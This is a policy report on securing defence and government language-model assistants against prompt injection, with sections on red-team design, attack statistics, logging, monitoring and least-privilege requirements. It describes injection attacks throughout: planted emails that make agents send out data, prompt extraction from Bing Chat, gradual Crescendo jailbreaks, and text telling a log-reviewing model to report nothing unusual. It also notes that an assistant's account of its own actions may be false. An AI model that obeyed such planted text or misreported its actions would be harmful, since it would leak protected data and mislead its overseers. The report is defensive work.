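No confirmed attack on a defence language model appears to be public. Marine Corps Times reports that former military officials expect prompt injection attacks on such systems soon. One of them, Liav Caspi, formerly of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compares a manipulated assistant to "a spy in your ranks". He does not describe an actual attack, and he has an interest in the warning because he co-founded a company that finds such flaws. Cody, a critic of the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, also wrote in September 2026 that this adoption had not yet led to a catastrophic breach.

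Some reports can be mistaken for evidence of an attack. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a database entry about use of the model by the National Security Agency and others, classifies the matter as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. An AI generated that assessment.

Attackers have reportedly used AI against governments, which is different from attacking a government's own model. According to Kinetics' *What the Mexico Government Breach Means for Your Business*, one person used Claude to attack several Mexican agencies in December 2025 and January 2026 and stole 150 gigabytes of records. Kinetics is an IT company writing for potential customers, so its figures need checking against a better source.

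| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Happened in government | Gottumukkala's reported uploads to ChatGPT; the Pentagon's photograph of a prompt; reported use of Claude against Mexican agencies |
| Shown in commercial products | EchoLeak, in which an email could make Copilot send out private data; a student's extraction of Bing Chat's hidden instructions |
| Shown in experiments | Retrieval of planted texts; theft of access keys through a planted email; AISI's simulated attacks |
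| Inferred | An attacker uses leaked prompts from a government assistant to plant a more convincing document and steal data |

The Bing Chat case described by NCSC-IE shows that a model can reveal its own standing instructions, so an attacker could learn how an assistant works without stealing any logs. NCSC-IE's examples of attacks on public bodies' AI are hypothetical. In one, a criminal makes a tax agency's AI agents pay false refunds.

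The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A defence department might keep an attack secret, and the victim might never notice one that leaves the user's answer unchanged. NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies found that few had monitoring specific to AI.

### Whether ordinary faults explain most of the risk

Ordinary faults, such as excess permissions, may cause more harm than planted documents. The reported government leaks came from an official with special permission to use ChatGPT and from a careless photograph. AISI's model reached other users' data through faulty access settings, without having to deceive another language model. Even in the invented attack, the only weakness specific to language models is that the model follows planted instructions. Logs that one technician can export, an account that can read everything and unrestricted outgoing email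 are ordinary security faults.

Ordinary faults probably also cause leaks more often than attacks do. Suppose the shared account causes one answer in 1,000 to include a passage the user is not allowed to read. An office that asks 200 questions a day would then have a leak every five days on average. Most of these leaks would reach a colleague, while a successful planted email would send the data to an adversary.

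Correcting the permissions would therefore prevent many leaks but would not stop the attack. If the assistant searched with the officer's own rights, the chance of reaching sensitive data might fall from 80 to 40 per cent. After the log leak, the 20 emails would still have a 20 per cent chance of success. Closing the outward channel would stop most of those thefts, but the officer's colleagues could still receive passages they are not allowed to read. There are too few public cases to show which problem does more harm.

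## Testing, authorising and monitoring the system

Few attacks on government assistants are made public, so an official deciding whether to approve an assistant cannot look up how often attacks succeed. The official has to rely on tests of that particular system, with its own documents, tools and settings. The owner first defines the system's boundary, gathers evidence about its parts and has a red team attack it. The authorising official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the owner monitors the system and asks for a new decision when it changes.

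### Defining the boundary

Assessors examine what is inside the system's boundary. For the headquarters assistant in the invented attack, the boundary should include the model, its standing instructions, the search software and index, the suppliers' mailbox, the email tool and the logs. If the owner drew the boundary around the chat server alone, testers could find the server secure without sending an email to the mailbox.

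Some connected systems, such as another office's personnel database, will stay outside the AI system's boundary. The Tailoring Guide requires agreements for these connections, and DoD says the agreements also keep network defenders from mistaking the AI system's activity for an intruder's.

Agencies do not always make such agreements. The Defense Department's inspector general tested 20 controls on Advana, a repository that collects data from across the department (DoW OIG, *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository*, 2026). Of the 387 non-financial systems that feed it, 78 had connected without an agreement. The department's AI office, which runs Advana, said it had not thought the controls were required for such a large and complicated system, but the auditors replied that the rule has no exceptions.

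Advana's faults would affect any language model assistant that searched it. The AI office did not regularly review ordinary users' accounts, and an account stayed open as long as its owner logged in at least every 180 days. Someone who had changed jobs could keep access to data they no longer needed, and an assistant searching with that person's rights would find that data. Of 29 users with special privileges, 26 had request forms that did not justify their access. The department has yet to resolve 10 of the audit's 12 recommendations with the auditors, partly because it wants to require agreements only for unusual connections.

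### Evidence about the infrastructure and the model

Under the Guide, the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), but the model instead goes through a separate process called Assess Only. The team adds the results to the infrastructure's authorisation file, including test data and records of how the model was bought and changed. An assessor reviews the whole file before it goes to the authorising official.

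This division lets several systems reuse the evidence about one model. But a model that is safe in a chatbot with no tools may be dangerous when it has access to an email account, so the file also needs a test of the assembled assistant. In its advice on suppliers, DoD recommends testing AI under realistic, hostile conditions. However, it lists CA-8 (penetration testing) only for systems in development. It also says there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough, so the team and the official have to agree on a standard.

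### Designing a red-team test

The red team should attack a copy of the system filled with invented documents, because a successful attack on the real one could cause a leak. Each restricted document should contain a unique phrase, so that software can recognise it in an answer or an outgoing email. For the headquarters assistant, the plan might be:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Send another unit's delivery plan to an outside address, or show it to an officer who may not read it |
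| Access | Test three attackers separately: an outsider who can email the mailbox, an outsider who also has a week of leaked prompts, and an insider with an ordinary account |
| Budget | Two weeks and 300 attempts for each attacker |
| Adaptation | The testers see why each attempt failed and change the next one |

A real outside attacker would rarely see why an attempt failed. Telling the testers why makes up for their limited time, since they have only two weeks and a foreign intelligence service could take a year.

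Software can do much of the adapting, but the testers should also try gradual attacks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes Crescendo, a method in which the attacker moves towards a forbidden request in small, harmless-looking steps. A test that starts a new conversation after every prompt would miss such an attack, so the insider's attempts should include long conversations.

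The red team should report three scores:

- **Disclosure:** the share of attempts in which restricted text reaches someone not entitled to it, by any channel.
- **Unauthorised action:** the share in which a tool does something the user did not ask for, even if no data leaves.
- **Blocked legitimate work:** the share of ordinary requests that the assistant refuses or fails to complete.

A combined score would hide the trade-off between the three scores, because an assistant that refuses every request would do perfectly on the first two while blocking every ordinary request. The third score is the percentage of ordinary requests that the assistant blocks. If it blocks 30 of 600, the score is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 7 per cent. Testers should take the first two scores from the records of the email program and document store, because the assistant's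 own account of its actions may be false.

Testers should also record how far each attempt got. Suppose the model follows the instructions in 90 of 300 planted emails, but a rule on outgoing email stops all 90. Both attack scores could be zero, even though the assistant depends entirely on that one rule to block these attacks. An official who knows this will be more careful about relaxing the rule later.

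### What a test without successful attacks can prove

Suppose none of 300 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

A success rate above 1 per cent is still possible after 300 attempts with no successes, but it would produce that result less than one time in 20. When no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts. A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

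Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The true rate may be far below the 1 per cent bound, but the test cannot show this.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but similar emails tend to succeed or fail together. If the 300 attempts were ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea had the same result, the test would contain only 30 independent results and the bound would be 9.5 per cent. The red team should therefore report how many different ideas it tried as well as the number of attempts.

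### Why fixed tests understate the danger

A fixed test measures how often a chosen set of attacks works, but a real attacker looks for the one that works best. Suppose there are 50 styles of attack, and the assistant resists 49 of them but always obeys the other one. If testers pick 20 styles at random and write 15 attacks in each, they have a 60 per cent chance of missing the weak style and recording no successes in 300 attempts. An attacker who tries each style once will find it within 50 attempts, and every later attack in that style will work.

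Adaptive attacks exposed the same gap in the earlier study of 12 defences. Fixed tests also become easier to pass as developers train their models on published attacks. They are still a low-effort way to compare two versions of the same system.

### The Pentagon's crowdsourced tests

The Pentagon has published brief results from an exercise that the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran for the department's AI office. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

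That is about four findings per person, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. The total also combines security weaknesses with biased answers and does not show whether each potential vulnerability was real. An official could not use the total to judge whether any of the three models was safe enough.

The choice of testers was sensible, however, because a clinician can recognise a dangerous summary that a security specialist would miss. A red team for the headquarters assistant could include logistics officers for the same reason. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an earlier exercise in spring 2024 that offered a bounty. Paying for each success may encourage testers to keep adapting their attacks.

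### Deciding whether to approve

The authorising official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. If the team cannot fix a serious weakness found in a scan, the Guide lets the official approve the system anyway, as long as the plan for dealing with the weakness includes a written justification. A system without adequate evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions.

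Conditional authorisation suits an assistant whose functions carry different risks. If the model obeyed 90 planted emails in testing, the official could allow it to search and draft but keep the email tool switched off until a new test gives better results. The official should also consider the upper bound on the attack success rate alongside the expected number of attempts. A bound of 1 per cent might be acceptable for an insider who would probably be caught after a few attempts, but not for outsiders who can email the mailbox every day.

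DoD says authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance should inform their decisions. In language models, performance and security are hard to separate. A model that follows an instruction in an email is performing badly, and the same failure is a security weakness the official has to judge.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said an authorisation to operate (ATO) can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date, ExecutiveGov reports. Such delays give agencies a reason to start without one. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that 73 of the department's 82 operational uses of AI had begun without an ATO.

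The inspectors interviewed technology officials and reviewed the department's 2024 list of AI uses, its policies and its security controls. They blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of securing it. The list relied on staff reporting their own AI once a year, so there may have been other unauthorised uses. The inspection covered every kind of AI and found a risk of data breaches, but no evidence that a breach had occurred. The department agreed to create a process by the end of 2026 for reviewing a system's ATO when someone adds AI to it.

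### Whether anyone is watching

Department policy requires monitoring, but the Guide says an authorising official may in certain cases accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if the justification is documented. Not monitoring would be hard to justify for an assistant that reads outside email, because the logs may contain the only sign of an attack.

GAO surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten came from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how common the problem is.

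The office that should advise such teams is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The department's inspector general began a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations in June 2026, according to DoW OIG's *Project Announcement* (2026).

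Thousands of health staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use the language model tools VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In an audit, the VA's inspector general found no way to measure how widely staff use them for clinical work. TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that 79 of the 135 prompts staff shared with the auditors were clinical. The VA had not classed the tools as high-impact, a label that would have required testing before deployment, and its AI leaders compared them to a search engine.

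The VA also had no way to identify records written with AI, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. If it found a fault in a model, it could not check the affected records. A defence agency would have the same problem after an attack that falsified answers, unless it labelled every saved answer with the conversation it came from.

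### What to log

The logs should let an investigator reconstruct each answer and action.

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| User, agent, time and conversation | Follows one request through the whole system |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and filters | Repeats the event under the same conditions |
| Retrieved passages, with their sources and markings | Finds the document that carried an instruction, and everyone whose prompts included it |
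| Tool requests, recipients and results | Shows what the agent did |
| Filter decisions and human approvals | Shows which defence failed |
| Full text of prompts and answers | Shows the attack and what it disclosed |

The last row is the most sensitive, so the full text should be kept in a separate, encrypted store that only a few investigators can open. The other records need protection too, because file names and recipients can reveal an operation. The assistant should be able to add records, but neither it nor its administrators should be able to change or delete them.

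Any export should need a second person's approval and raise an alert. In the invented attack, this could have stopped the technician from uploading a week of prompts to a supplier's support site.

An agency may want a language model to review the logs, since people cannot read millions of prompts. But the model would also read the attacker's text, which could contain an instruction to report nothing unusual. The model should therefore have no tools, and the agency should not close a case on the model's verdict alone.

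### Signs of an attack

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so most should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

| Sign | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to email an address the user never mentioned | Injection | An approved mailing list |
| One new outside document turns up in answers to unrelated questions | Injection | A notice that concerns everyone |
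| The assistant searches for units the question did not mention | Injection | A question with a wide scope |
| One account asks the same question about each unit in turn | Bulk extraction from the store | A quarterly report |
| Many prompts begin with the openings of standard reports | Extraction of training text | Someone completing forms |

A daily limit alone will not catch someone who copies the document store slowly. Suppose an ordinary user's questions retrieve 200 passages a day and the alarm sounds at 1,000. Someone who retrieves 900 new passages a day could copy a store of 100,000 in about 16 weeks without setting it off. The software should also count how many different passages each account has retrieved over several months. The thief's total would grow faster than an ordinary user's, because ordinary users keep returning to the same documents.

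### Changes that call for a retest

The Guide says that adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The security team must first check that the model does not introduce unacceptable risk, and the authorising official makes the final decision. The system should get a new authorisation if its risk changes.

This saves assessors from re-examining servers that have not changed, which is useful for a platform like GenAI.mil that gained two models in one day. But a new model can greatly change the risk even if the servers stay the same. In the public competition, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. The official therefore needs new test results before concluding that the risk has not changed. The Guide calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model, but these scans do not measure whether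 the model obeys instructions in planted emails.

The Guide's list for deployed systems also leaves out CM-3 and CM-4, the controls for approving changes and analysing their effect on security. An owner could use these triggers instead:

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | It obeys instructions the old one ignored, or refuses more work | All three scores, with adaptive attacks |
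| New tool or wider permissions | A successful injection can do more harm | Unauthorised actions with the new tool |
| New data source | Outsiders gain a way in, or the search reaches more sensitive text | Disclosure, with documents planted in the new source |
| Standing instructions | The assistant ignores an old limit or blocks ordinary work | The fixed tests, then adaptive attacks if the results get worse |
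| Filter or search settings | Planted text gets through, or passages reach the wrong user | Disclosure and blocked work |

Small differences between versions may be due to chance. Suppose one attack from a fixed set of 100 succeeded against the old version and five succeed against the new one. If the two were equally resistant, a result at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur about one time in ten. The team should run more attacks before deciding that the new version is worse, and keep the old one running in the meantime.

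An agency could run the fixed tests automatically every night to provide the continuous monitoring that the Department of War wants under its new Construct. These tests might also reveal a change the supplier had not announced. Adaptive tests would still need people and time, so the agency could run them after major changes and at least once a year, alongside the annual control review that the Guide requires.

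### Responding to an attack

When an alarm suggests that an attacker is controlling the assistant, the response might be:

1. **Cut off the tools.** Administrators withdraw the agent's access to email and other systems, starting with anything that can send data out. Staff may still be able to use it as a plain chatbot.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the logs, the search index, the standing instructions and any saved memory before changing them.
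3. **Find the planted text.** They isolate the document and look for copies in projects, summaries and other agents' memories.
4. **Trace the damage.** The logs show whose prompts included the text, which data left and what the agent did. Exposed data goes through the procedure for spills, and staff replace any stolen passwords and correct any altered records.
5. **Restore a known version.** They return the model, standing instructions, settings and index to a state from before the attack.
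6. **Test again.** The red team repeats the attack and tries variations of it, and the authorising official decides whether to switch the tools back on.

The first response to an alert may have to be automatic, because an agent can send many emails before anyone reads the alert. But an attacker could then trigger the alert on purpose to disrupt work. The automatic response should therefore be as narrow as suspending one agent's email tool, which does less damage than shutting down the whole platform.

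Reinstalling the model is not enough when the attack came from a planted document. If the document arrived on 3 March and staff noticed the attack on 20 March, a backup from 10 March would restore the document too. Administrators would have to restore a backup from 2 March, then check the later documents before adding them.

For deployed systems, the Guide lists controls for handling incidents, backing up the system and keeping earlier configurations, but it does not specify which parts of a language-model system belong to a configuration. An owner who saves only the model and its server settings could not undo a change to the standing instructions or the index. Staff would discover this omission in a practice exercise only if they restored the old version and asked it a few questions.

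## What tailored guidelines would need to require

Most existing guidance leaves readers to decide how much protection is enough. An assessor who has to pass or fail a system needs requirements that a colleague would apply in the same way.

US standards for protecting CUI already come with checks of this kind. One is whether "processes acting on behalf of authorized users are identified", according to myctrl.tools' *Limit System Access Assessment*. An assessor can request the list and compare it with the programs running on the system. NCSC-IE instead writes its guidelines as questions, such as whether security is as important a consideration as what the system will do. That question may start a useful discussion, but two assessors could answer it differently. For detailed audits, NCSC-IE refers readers to the standards of ETSI, a European standards body.

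### Requirements an assessor can check

The table lists ten proposed requirements for an assistant that holds CUI and can act through tools. The numbers are starting points that an authorising official could change for a particular system.

| Subject | Requirement | Reason | Responsible person | Evidence | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | The upload window shows the highest marking the system accepts, and the gateway blocks files marked higher | Staff forget which system they are using | System owner | Results for 20 test files with different markings | New gateway software |
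| Aggregation | A classification officer reviews 50 answers drawn from several sources each quarter | Permitted texts can reveal a secret together | Information owner | Signed record of the answers and decisions | New data source |
| Logs | Full prompts are in a separate encrypted store, and every export needs two people | Logs hold copies from all other parts | Log administrator | A failed attempt by one person to export them | New administrator or support contract |
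| Training data | The team lists every training document, and only people who may read them all can use the model | The model may reproduce the text | Data owner | Document list and an extraction test with planted secrets | Any further training |
| Retrieval permissions | The assistant never returns a passage that the person asking may not read | The model cannot keep a passage secret | Search engineer | 100 questions from two test accounts | New search software or document store |
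| Untrusted text | Software labels outside text and keeps the label on every copy | Planted instructions can survive in summaries and saved projects | System owner | A test email traced through all its copies | New source or type of memory |
| Agent actions | A person approves the address and full content of anything an agent sends outside the unit | The model may obey an attacker | Agent's named owner | The email program's records of test attacks | New tool or permission |
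| Suppliers | The supplier gives 14 days' notice of a model change and keeps the old version running for 60 days | A new version may behave differently | Contracting officer | Contract terms and the fingerprint of the running version | New version or subcontractor |
| Testing | An independent red team makes at least 300 adaptive attempts, and none discloses restricted text | Fixed tests miss new attacks | Red-team leader | Full results, including the number of different ideas tried | New model, tool or data source |
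| Incidents | Staff can cut off an agent's tools within 10 minutes and restore an earlier state within a day | An agent can do harm quickly | Incident manager | A timed exercise twice a year | A real incident or a new platform |

Each requirement has one responsible person because people easily neglect a duty they share. DoD lists seven groups, from data scientists to end users, that help secure data and models during development. All seven may have work to do, but the assessor needs to know whom to ask when a test fails.

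Under the aggregation requirement, an assessor can confirm that an officer reviewed 50 answers, but not that the system reveals no secrets, because nobody can list every combination of harmless facts that would reveal one. The guideline should state this limit, or officials may take ten passes as proof that the system is safe.

If a system fails a requirement, any exception the authorising official grants should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Otherwise, the exception could last as long as the system.

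### Least privilege, rewritten

AC-6 is sound but too vague to determine how an assistant should search. It limits the access of "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to what their tasks require, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Search software is one of these processes, so the control already applies to it. But a team could argue that the software's task is to search the whole store and that it therefore needs an account that can read everything.

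The only draft overlay so far would not settle this argument. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) extends the explanation of AC-6 to AI agents and suggests that organisations "consider" giving each service its own identity. An organisation could consider this, decide against it and still comply. NIST expands the explanations of all 11 controls in the outline and, for one, specifies when to scan for vulnerabilities, but it does not reword any of the requirements.

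The version below adds conditions that a configuration can fail. It assumes that the agency already manages staff accounts and document permissions.

**AC-6 (least privilege) for systems that use a language model**

A process that acts for a person, such as search software or an agent, may access only what that person is allowed to access, and only as much of it as the current task requires. Instructions to the model do not count as a limit on access.

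A retrieval assistant meets this control if:

1. The document store checks every search against the permissions of the person asking.
2. Software removes forbidden passages before it ranks the results and before any text reaches the model.
3. A person who loses access to a document can no longer get its text through the assistant after 15 minutes.
4. Only people who may read all the sources of a saved answer can open it.
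5. The assistant cannot change documents or permissions.

An agent that sends email meets this control if:

1. It has its own identity, a named owner and a written list of the records and tools its task requires.
2. It can reach a record only if the user's permissions, the agent's own permissions and the task list all allow it.
3. It opens email from outside the unit in a fresh session, which contains nothing the sender may not see and gives no access to anything else.
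4. It sends at most 20 messages an hour inside the unit. A person approves the address, text and attachments of any message to an outside address.
5. Neither the agent nor its user can change these limits.

The agent's access in a session is the overlap of four sets:

access = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ S

An agent can reach a document only if the user may read it, the agent may read it and the task requires it. If the session contains text from an outside sender, that sender must also be allowed to see the document. Suppose an officer may read 4,000 documents, her agent may read 600 of them, and answering suppliers requires 80 of the 600. The agent can reach those 80 documents in an ordinary session. If a supplier may see only 6 of them, the agent can reach only those 6 after opening the supplier's email.

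The session has to be fresh because withdrawing access does not remove anything already in the prompt. If the agent read all 80 documents and then opened the email, an instruction in the email could make it send out their contents.

| | Passing configuration | Failing configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval assistant | The captain's identity goes with every search, and the store returns only her battalion's schedule | A shared account reads the whole store, and the standing instructions tell the model to keep the brigade's plans secret |
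| Email agent | The agent opens a supplier's email in a fresh session, looks up that supplier's orders and drafts a reply for a clerk to approve | The agent uses its builder's account, keeps all the week's deliveries in memory and replies to any address |

An assessor could check the assistant by withdrawing a test account's access to a document, waiting 15 minutes and asking about it again. The assessor could check the agent by sending an email from an outside address with a request for a planted phrase, then looking for the phrase in the email program's records.

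Some older document stores can't check each person's identity, so an assistant that searches them would fail the requirement. The agency could copy groups of documents into separate stores, each open only to people who may read everything in it. Even if a configuration passes, a colleague could plant an instruction for the assistant in an internal document, and a false document could produce a false answer.

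### Which requirements suit which setting

A guideline that treats every system like a secret one would waste effort, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

| Setting | What to add or change | What would be excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Only named editors can change the source documents, and users can see the source of each answer | Search permissions for each reader, aggregation reviews and tests for memorised text |
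| CUI | The ten requirements as written | A separate model for every office |
| Classified networks | Separate models, stores and logs for each level, with further limits for each operation, and a check on every file from another network | Rules for internet links if the network has none |
| Coalition sharing | Each answer goes only to countries that may read all its sources, and each country manages its own staff accounts | Making every country use the same assistant |
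| Field equipment | A small document store, a copy of permissions that expires, and no sending until the link returns | Live monitoring and 15-minute permission updates |

Every system, whatever its purpose, needs a named owner, a record of what its tools do, a way to disconnect those tools and a test of the complete system after a major change. No assistant should have more access than the person it works for. For a chatbot that only answers questions from published web pages, the record could be brief and the test could take an afternoon.

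DoD already bases its cloud security requirements on how sensitive the data is. A cloud service with a civilian federal authorisation qualifies for public information at level 2, but has to meet additional defence controls before it can hold CUI. For language models, guidelines should also base requirements on what the system can do. An agent that handles only public information could still do serious harm if it can edit an official website. Even a public chatbot may need protected logs, because people could type in their medical or financial details.

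In a coalition, release markings name the countries whose staff may read a document. Suppose one report may go to Britain and Australia and another to Britain and Poland. A summary that draws on both may go only to Britain, and a summary of ten reports may not be releasable to any partner. The assistant can avoid this by searching only documents that the person asking may read, so a Polish officer gets a summary of only the reports releasable to Poland. If that officer wants to share the summary with an Australian colleague, the software has to check whether the sources may also go to Australia. Users' questions can also be sensitive, so each country should keep its own logs.

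Equipment in the field may lose its connection for days and be unable to check permissions on a central server. It could store a signed copy of the permissions that expires after 72 hours. After that, the assistant should fall back on manuals that everyone with the device may read, because a unit under fire may still need repair instructions. The device may lack the computing power for live monitoring, so it could keep a short local record and upload it later. An enemy who captures the device would have unlimited time to attack the model, so the device should hold only the documents needed for the mission.

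### Whether more rules are needed

NCSC-IE comes closest to the view that existing controls are enough if agencies apply them. It says many of its measures are ordinary security controls whose value lies in consistent use, though it also wants to address AI-specific risks where necessary. The missing ATOs at the Agriculture Department and the missing agreements for the Pentagon's Advana repository support this view. In both cases people did not follow an existing rule, so they might have ignored a new one too.

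Others want rules written specifically for AI, and Yorkman and Reith recommend frameworks tailored to defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* includes section 1513, which orders a security framework for AI that the department buys. Ferraro calls the provision "an important first" in the legal commentary *CMMC for AI*. In section 1533, Congress has also ordered a framework for assessing AI models. It must include testing procedures and security requirements and is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ambiguity in AC-6 supports the case for AI-specific rules, because a team could follow the control in good faith and still give its search software access to everything.

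New rules can build on the old ones rather than replace them, as both the policy under section 1512 and NIST's overlays are meant to do. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether each team should interpret the controls alone or one body should do it for everyone.

A more pessimistic view is that no guideline can make some uses safe while prompt injection remains unsolved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly thinks a language model may be wrong for a job if the remaining risk is too high. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries also urged caution about agents in May 2026. CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance and listed risks including privilege escalation, in which an attacker or program gains more access than it should have.

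Accounts differ on how strictly the six agencies would limit AI agents. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies would allow agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most work with CUI. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes advice to start with lower-risk tasks, which leaves room to expand later. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage that prioritises containing risk over efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". That wording suggests the limit is temporary, though Autokaam and PAI Platform are both obscure websites.

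The Pentagon's leaders are more worried about delay. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered staff to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorisations to operate (ATOs) and testing, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". He may mean faster approvals rather than fewer, and the strategy does not claim that existing controls are enough. It argues that delay also carries risks, which the department should weigh as it would in a war.

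According to Lawfare, the department and Congress are broadly aligned on AI cybersecurity, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes secure use. Lawfare also warns that the department's assessment framework may emphasize safety less than the law suggests. The board cannot waive a duty that Congress has written into law, but it may be able to waive a detailed rule that the department adds itself, such as two-person approval for log exports.

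The department's own policies also conflict. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, joined the guidance on agents less than four months after the strategy appeared. The strategy plans to use agents for work that is not low-risk, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Existing controls are probably enough for accounts, permissions and logs once someone has defined how they apply to an assistant. They are not enough to protect against planted instructions, but a guideline can still forbid any agent from having access to sensitive data, reading outside text and being able to send data out unchecked, all at once. For now, people should do any task that requires all three.

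### Objections to tailored guidelines

Delay is the most serious objection. The strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. A two-week red-team test would leave about 16 days for delivery, repairs and the official's decision. That is enough time if the supplier delivers promptly and the testers find nothing serious, but one bad result could use up the rest of the month.

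A staged release would reduce the delay. After a day of fixed tests, staff could use the new model as a chatbot without tools or access to documents, while the old model continues to run the agents. The new model would get its tools once it passed the red-team test. Agencies can also share test results, which DoD encourages provided that the receiving agency checks whether the evidence fits its own use.

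Critics of delay have some evidence. Service members' reports of public chatbot use before GenAI.mil suggest that slow approval can itself lead to leaks. However, an approved plain chatbot is enough to solve that problem, so that risk does not justify giving an untested agent access to email.

Tailored guidelines could also create too much paperwork. NIST's outline of an overlay for predictive AI has 11 controls, and NIST lists 48 more that it might include. One of the 48 covers automatic voltage controls for power equipment, although the outline's two example uses are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants. If NIST adds controls like this, the overlay could become a long checklist with little connection to AI.

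Much of the evidence for the ten requirements could come from test software and system records, and few people would then have to write reports. According to AGORA, Congress has also told the department to weigh costs against benefits in the framework for AI it buys. The burden may still not be small, and staff who already skip a basic approval would have even more reason to skip a longer one.

Guidance can also be out of date before it is finished. NIST planned to publish drafts of its first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. In early December NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) still listed neither draft. At the Pentagon's intended pace, a model could be replaced several times before one overlay is written. But a rule that an assistant may read only what its user is allowed to read can apply to any model.

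Finally, published guidance might help attackers, but probably not much. They can already read detailed research on prompt injection, and MITRE publishes its ATLAS catalogue openly. NIST quotes a warning from its own catalogue of attacks that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract", but this refers to knowledge of a particular model's training data, which a general rule does not reveal. In the invented attack on a headquarters, the intruder benefited from the staff's exact questions rather than from knowing which controls applied.

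An agency should publish its requirements so that suppliers and allies can read and meet them. It should restrict test results, alarm thresholds and the list of current exceptions, because an attacker could use them to decide where to start.

### Principles and technical annexes

The guideline should separate principles that rarely change from technical details that change with the products.

| Principle | Details for the annex |
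|---|---|
| A process has no more access than the person it works for | The settings that achieve this in each approved product |
| No agent combines sensitive data, outside text and an unchecked way to send data out | The channels through which current products can send data |
| A red team attacks the complete system and adapts its attacks | Current styles of attack, the number of attempts and the pass mark |
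| Staff can cut off the tools and restore an earlier state | The steps for each platform |

Officials could review the principles every three years. A small technical team could revise the annex every three months, or within days of an important new attack. NCSC-IE similarly calls its guidelines a "living resource" and promises supplementary notes.

The technical team should be able to make a requirement stricter on its own, but should need approval from the official responsible for the principles to weaken one. Otherwise, a team under pressure to approve a model could lower the pass mark. Each change should also come with a list of the systems it affects, so that a new setting for one email program does not require retesting every assistant.

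### Measuring whether a guideline works

An agency can first check whether assessors interpret the guideline in the same way. Suppose two teams separately assess four systems against the ten requirements, which gives 40 judgements, and they agree on 34, or 85 per cent. If each team passes 80 per cent of the items, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

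kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.53 would suggest that some requirements need clearer wording.

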